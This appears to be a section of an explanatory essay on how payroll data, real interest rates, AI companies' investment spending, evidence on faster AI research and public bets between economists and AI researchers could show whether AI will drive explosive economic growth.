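Payroll records may show earlier whether AI replaces workers or helps them. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Young workers did worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. But this age group is only about 7 percent of the sample, the gap disappears among older workers,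 and some researchers attribute similar patterns to remote work.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If the drop began in mid-2026, capital's share would have to rise by about 4 points a year, roughly nine times the pace Nordhaus measured. One or two years of data would show whether capital's share was rising that fast.

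### Interest rates

Investors act on what they expect, so financial markets could react years before the economy changes. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish recommend watching long-term real interest rates, which are the rates on long-term loans after subtracting inflation.

A rise in interest rates would show that investors expected something extraordinary, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad. People save to have money when they will need it more. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save for then and might prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by then has no reason to save either. In both cases there are fewer lenders, so borrowers have to pay higher rates.

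In the standard model of saving,

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption + yearly chance of extinction

where ρ is again how much people discount the future and η is how quickly extra spending loses its value. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Ordinary growth with a 2 percent chance of extinction every year gives 5 percent.

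Nordhaus expects real interest rates to fall to zero as machines become superintelligent. That is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more, so borrowers could afford to pay higher rates. In Korinek and Suh's simulated economy, which grows by 18 percent a year, capital earns a real return of 40 percent.

Chow and colleagues tested whether higher expected growth raises real rates. The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada all sell bonds whose payments rise with prices, so their yields show the real rate directly. When real rates were higher, GDP tended to grow faster over the next 10 to 20 years. The researchers found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. They also used bursts of valuable patents to isolate changes in expected growth, and found that real rates rose when expected growth did.

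The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. By 2022 these bonds had existed for 23 to 37 years, which covers only one or two separate 15-year periods in each country. Nobody has observed a market in which investors expected growth of 30 percent.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the real rate on 30-year American government bonds at 2.7 percent in May 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the 10-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range, and had rated it neutral in the previous version of its tracker. Investors are not certain that explosive growth is coming.

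Investors could see a fair chance of AI transforming the economy without long-term interest rates rising much. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that, within thirty years, everyone will either be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters or be dead. A dollar promised in thirty years would then be useful in only 80 percent of cases, so the price of that promise would fall by up to 20 percent. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 0.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate.

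| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond pays out | Most it adds to the 10-year rate | Most it adds to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Many other things can move the 30-year rate by 0.7 points. Governments that run large deficits and companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings, which raises real rates even if the data centres turn out to be useless. A central bank can also raise real rates by selling its bonds or fighting inflation. A rate of 2.7 percent could therefore mean that investors ignore AI or that they see a one-in-five chance of an upheaval by the 2050s. The 10-year rate is a better test of predictions for the next decade, because an even chance of an upheaval by 2036 could add almost 7 points to it.

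Uncertainty also weakens the signal from interest rates in Wachter and Wachter's model. Expected growth is much faster than today's, but the rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point because cautious people save in case the boom never comes. Share prices are even harder to interpret because, as Chow and colleagues point out, faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

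### What companies' spending implies

Companies also show what they expect by what they build. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works for the investment firm Point72, calculated how much more productive AI must have become to justify its biggest investors' spending.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, which implies a starting stock of $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). The firms invested $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Investment from 2024 through 2027 would total $2,452 billion.

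In their model, a firm whose technology becomes x times as productive wants x times as much capital. It builds up to that level in the first year, then replaces a quarter of it in each of the next three:

2,452 = 620 × (x − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × x

This gives x ≈ 2.7. The AI sector began as about 3 percent of the economy, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. That is a level effect, though much larger than Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66 percent gain in TFP over ten years.

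Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030, a probability they chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. If neither happens, AI is 8 percent of the economy by 2030 and the gain in GDP stays at 5 points. If both happen, AI is 39 percent and the gain is 58 points (elsewhere in the paper they give about 40). The spending data therefore support the 5-point gain, but the 58-point gain depends on an assumption about further jumps.

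Even the 5 points depend on the companies being right. If they invest no more in 2027 than in 2026, x falls to 2.4. Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending could be a bubble, like the building of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP during that boom, and by their method it would have been proof of a leap in productivity. They expect AI investment to reach 3.4 percent of GDP in 2027. Each company may also be building as if it will beat the others, although they can't all win.

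For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer growth from share prices. Large American companies pay annual dividends of about 1 percent of their value, and investors want a real return of about 8 percent, so dividends would have to grow by about 7 percent a year. They match this growth by giving the AI sector a 4 percent chance each year of another jump. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks were worth another 1.5 percent of company value a year, total payouts would need to grow by only about 5.4 percent a year.

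### Faster AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, the evidence should appear first inside AI companies, where outsiders rarely see it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk from automated research and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion. METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

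METR has since published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that the trend is accelerating, mentions METR's finding that Anthropic has recently improved its models about twice as fast as before.

In Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, this evidence bears on the software term, fS/βS, where fS is the share of software research that AI does and βS measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. But the same doubling of speed is compatible with very different values of this term. Assuming an elasticity of 1, research effort doubles if AI does 10 percent of the research and a company runs 1,000 times as many AI workers. It also doubles if AI does half the research and the company runs four times as many. If βS is 1, the software term is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

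Nor does a doubling show that progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, list figures that companies could safely publish to help settle that:

- how fast the efficiency of their software is growing
- how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI
- what share of technical advances AI produces

The spending figures would come close to measuring fS directly.

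Faster software research would not settle the other three terms, which are hardware, general science and production. For hardware, which matters most, the evidence would be chip companies keeping up their pace of improvement with fewer engineers. In general science, research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues found to be falling, would have to start rising in fields such as crops and medicine. In production, capital's full share of spending on electronics would have to rise. This evidence would take longer to appear than faster software research, because it takes time to build factories, grow crops and run clinical trials.

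### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet on a version of the question that GDP can settle by a fixed date. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Andrew Ho and Benjamin Moll, the economist who set out five conditions for double-digit growth with Imas, win. The rise is measured from the highest quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. The bet counts only humans in the population, even if statisticians begin to include AI systems.

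The believers staked $60,000 against $240,000, so they break even if their chance of winning is 60 ÷ 300, or 20 percent. The bettors may not be far apart, since they only need to fall on opposite sides of 20 percent for both to find the bet worthwhile. But Alex Tabarrok, who would side with Moll, writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that the disagreement is genuine.

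The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made similar bets in 2023 with Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan, who published the terms in the Bet On It post *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in any year before 2043. He also wins the bet with Sanders if world energy use rises by that much. The odds were again four to one, with $4,000 against $1,000 in one bet and $2,000 against $500 in the other. Caplan thought he would probably lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett, but he doubts that output can grow so fast when builders wait a decade for permits.

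Barnett and his opponents will pay in shares bought in 2023, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum after explosive growth. The 2026 bettors adjust their stakes only for inflation, so the believers would collect when everyone was richer and money mattered less. If income were 15 percent higher and η were 2, they would need about a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. This effect matters less to MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

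Either side could win for reasons that reveal little about long-run growth.

| Income per person from 2027 to 2033 | Winners | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2% a year | Moll and Ho | Explosive growth did not come by 2033; it could still come later |
| Grows 10% a year | Moll and Ho | Income nearly doubled in seven years, so most forecasts were far too low |
| Jumps 15% in one year, then grows 2% a year | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | AI had a large effect on the level of income, perhaps none on its long-run growth rate |
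| Grows 15%, then 20%, then 25% | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Growth was feeding on itself, though it could still reach a limit |

Even very fast growth could fall short of the threshold. Total GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. If the population grew by half a percent, GDP per person would grow by 14.8 percent, just below the threshold. Wachter and Wachter quote Musk's prediction that the economy will probably double in five or six years, which requires steady growth of between 12 and 15 percent a year. Moll and Ho could therefore win their bet even if Musk was right.

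A loss should still make the believers somewhat less confident. Suppose one of them thought growth had a 20 percent chance of reaching 15 percent by the end of 2033 and a 60 percent chance of doing so by 2100. If growth had not reached that rate by the end of 2033, the believer should lower the chance for 2100 to 50 percent.
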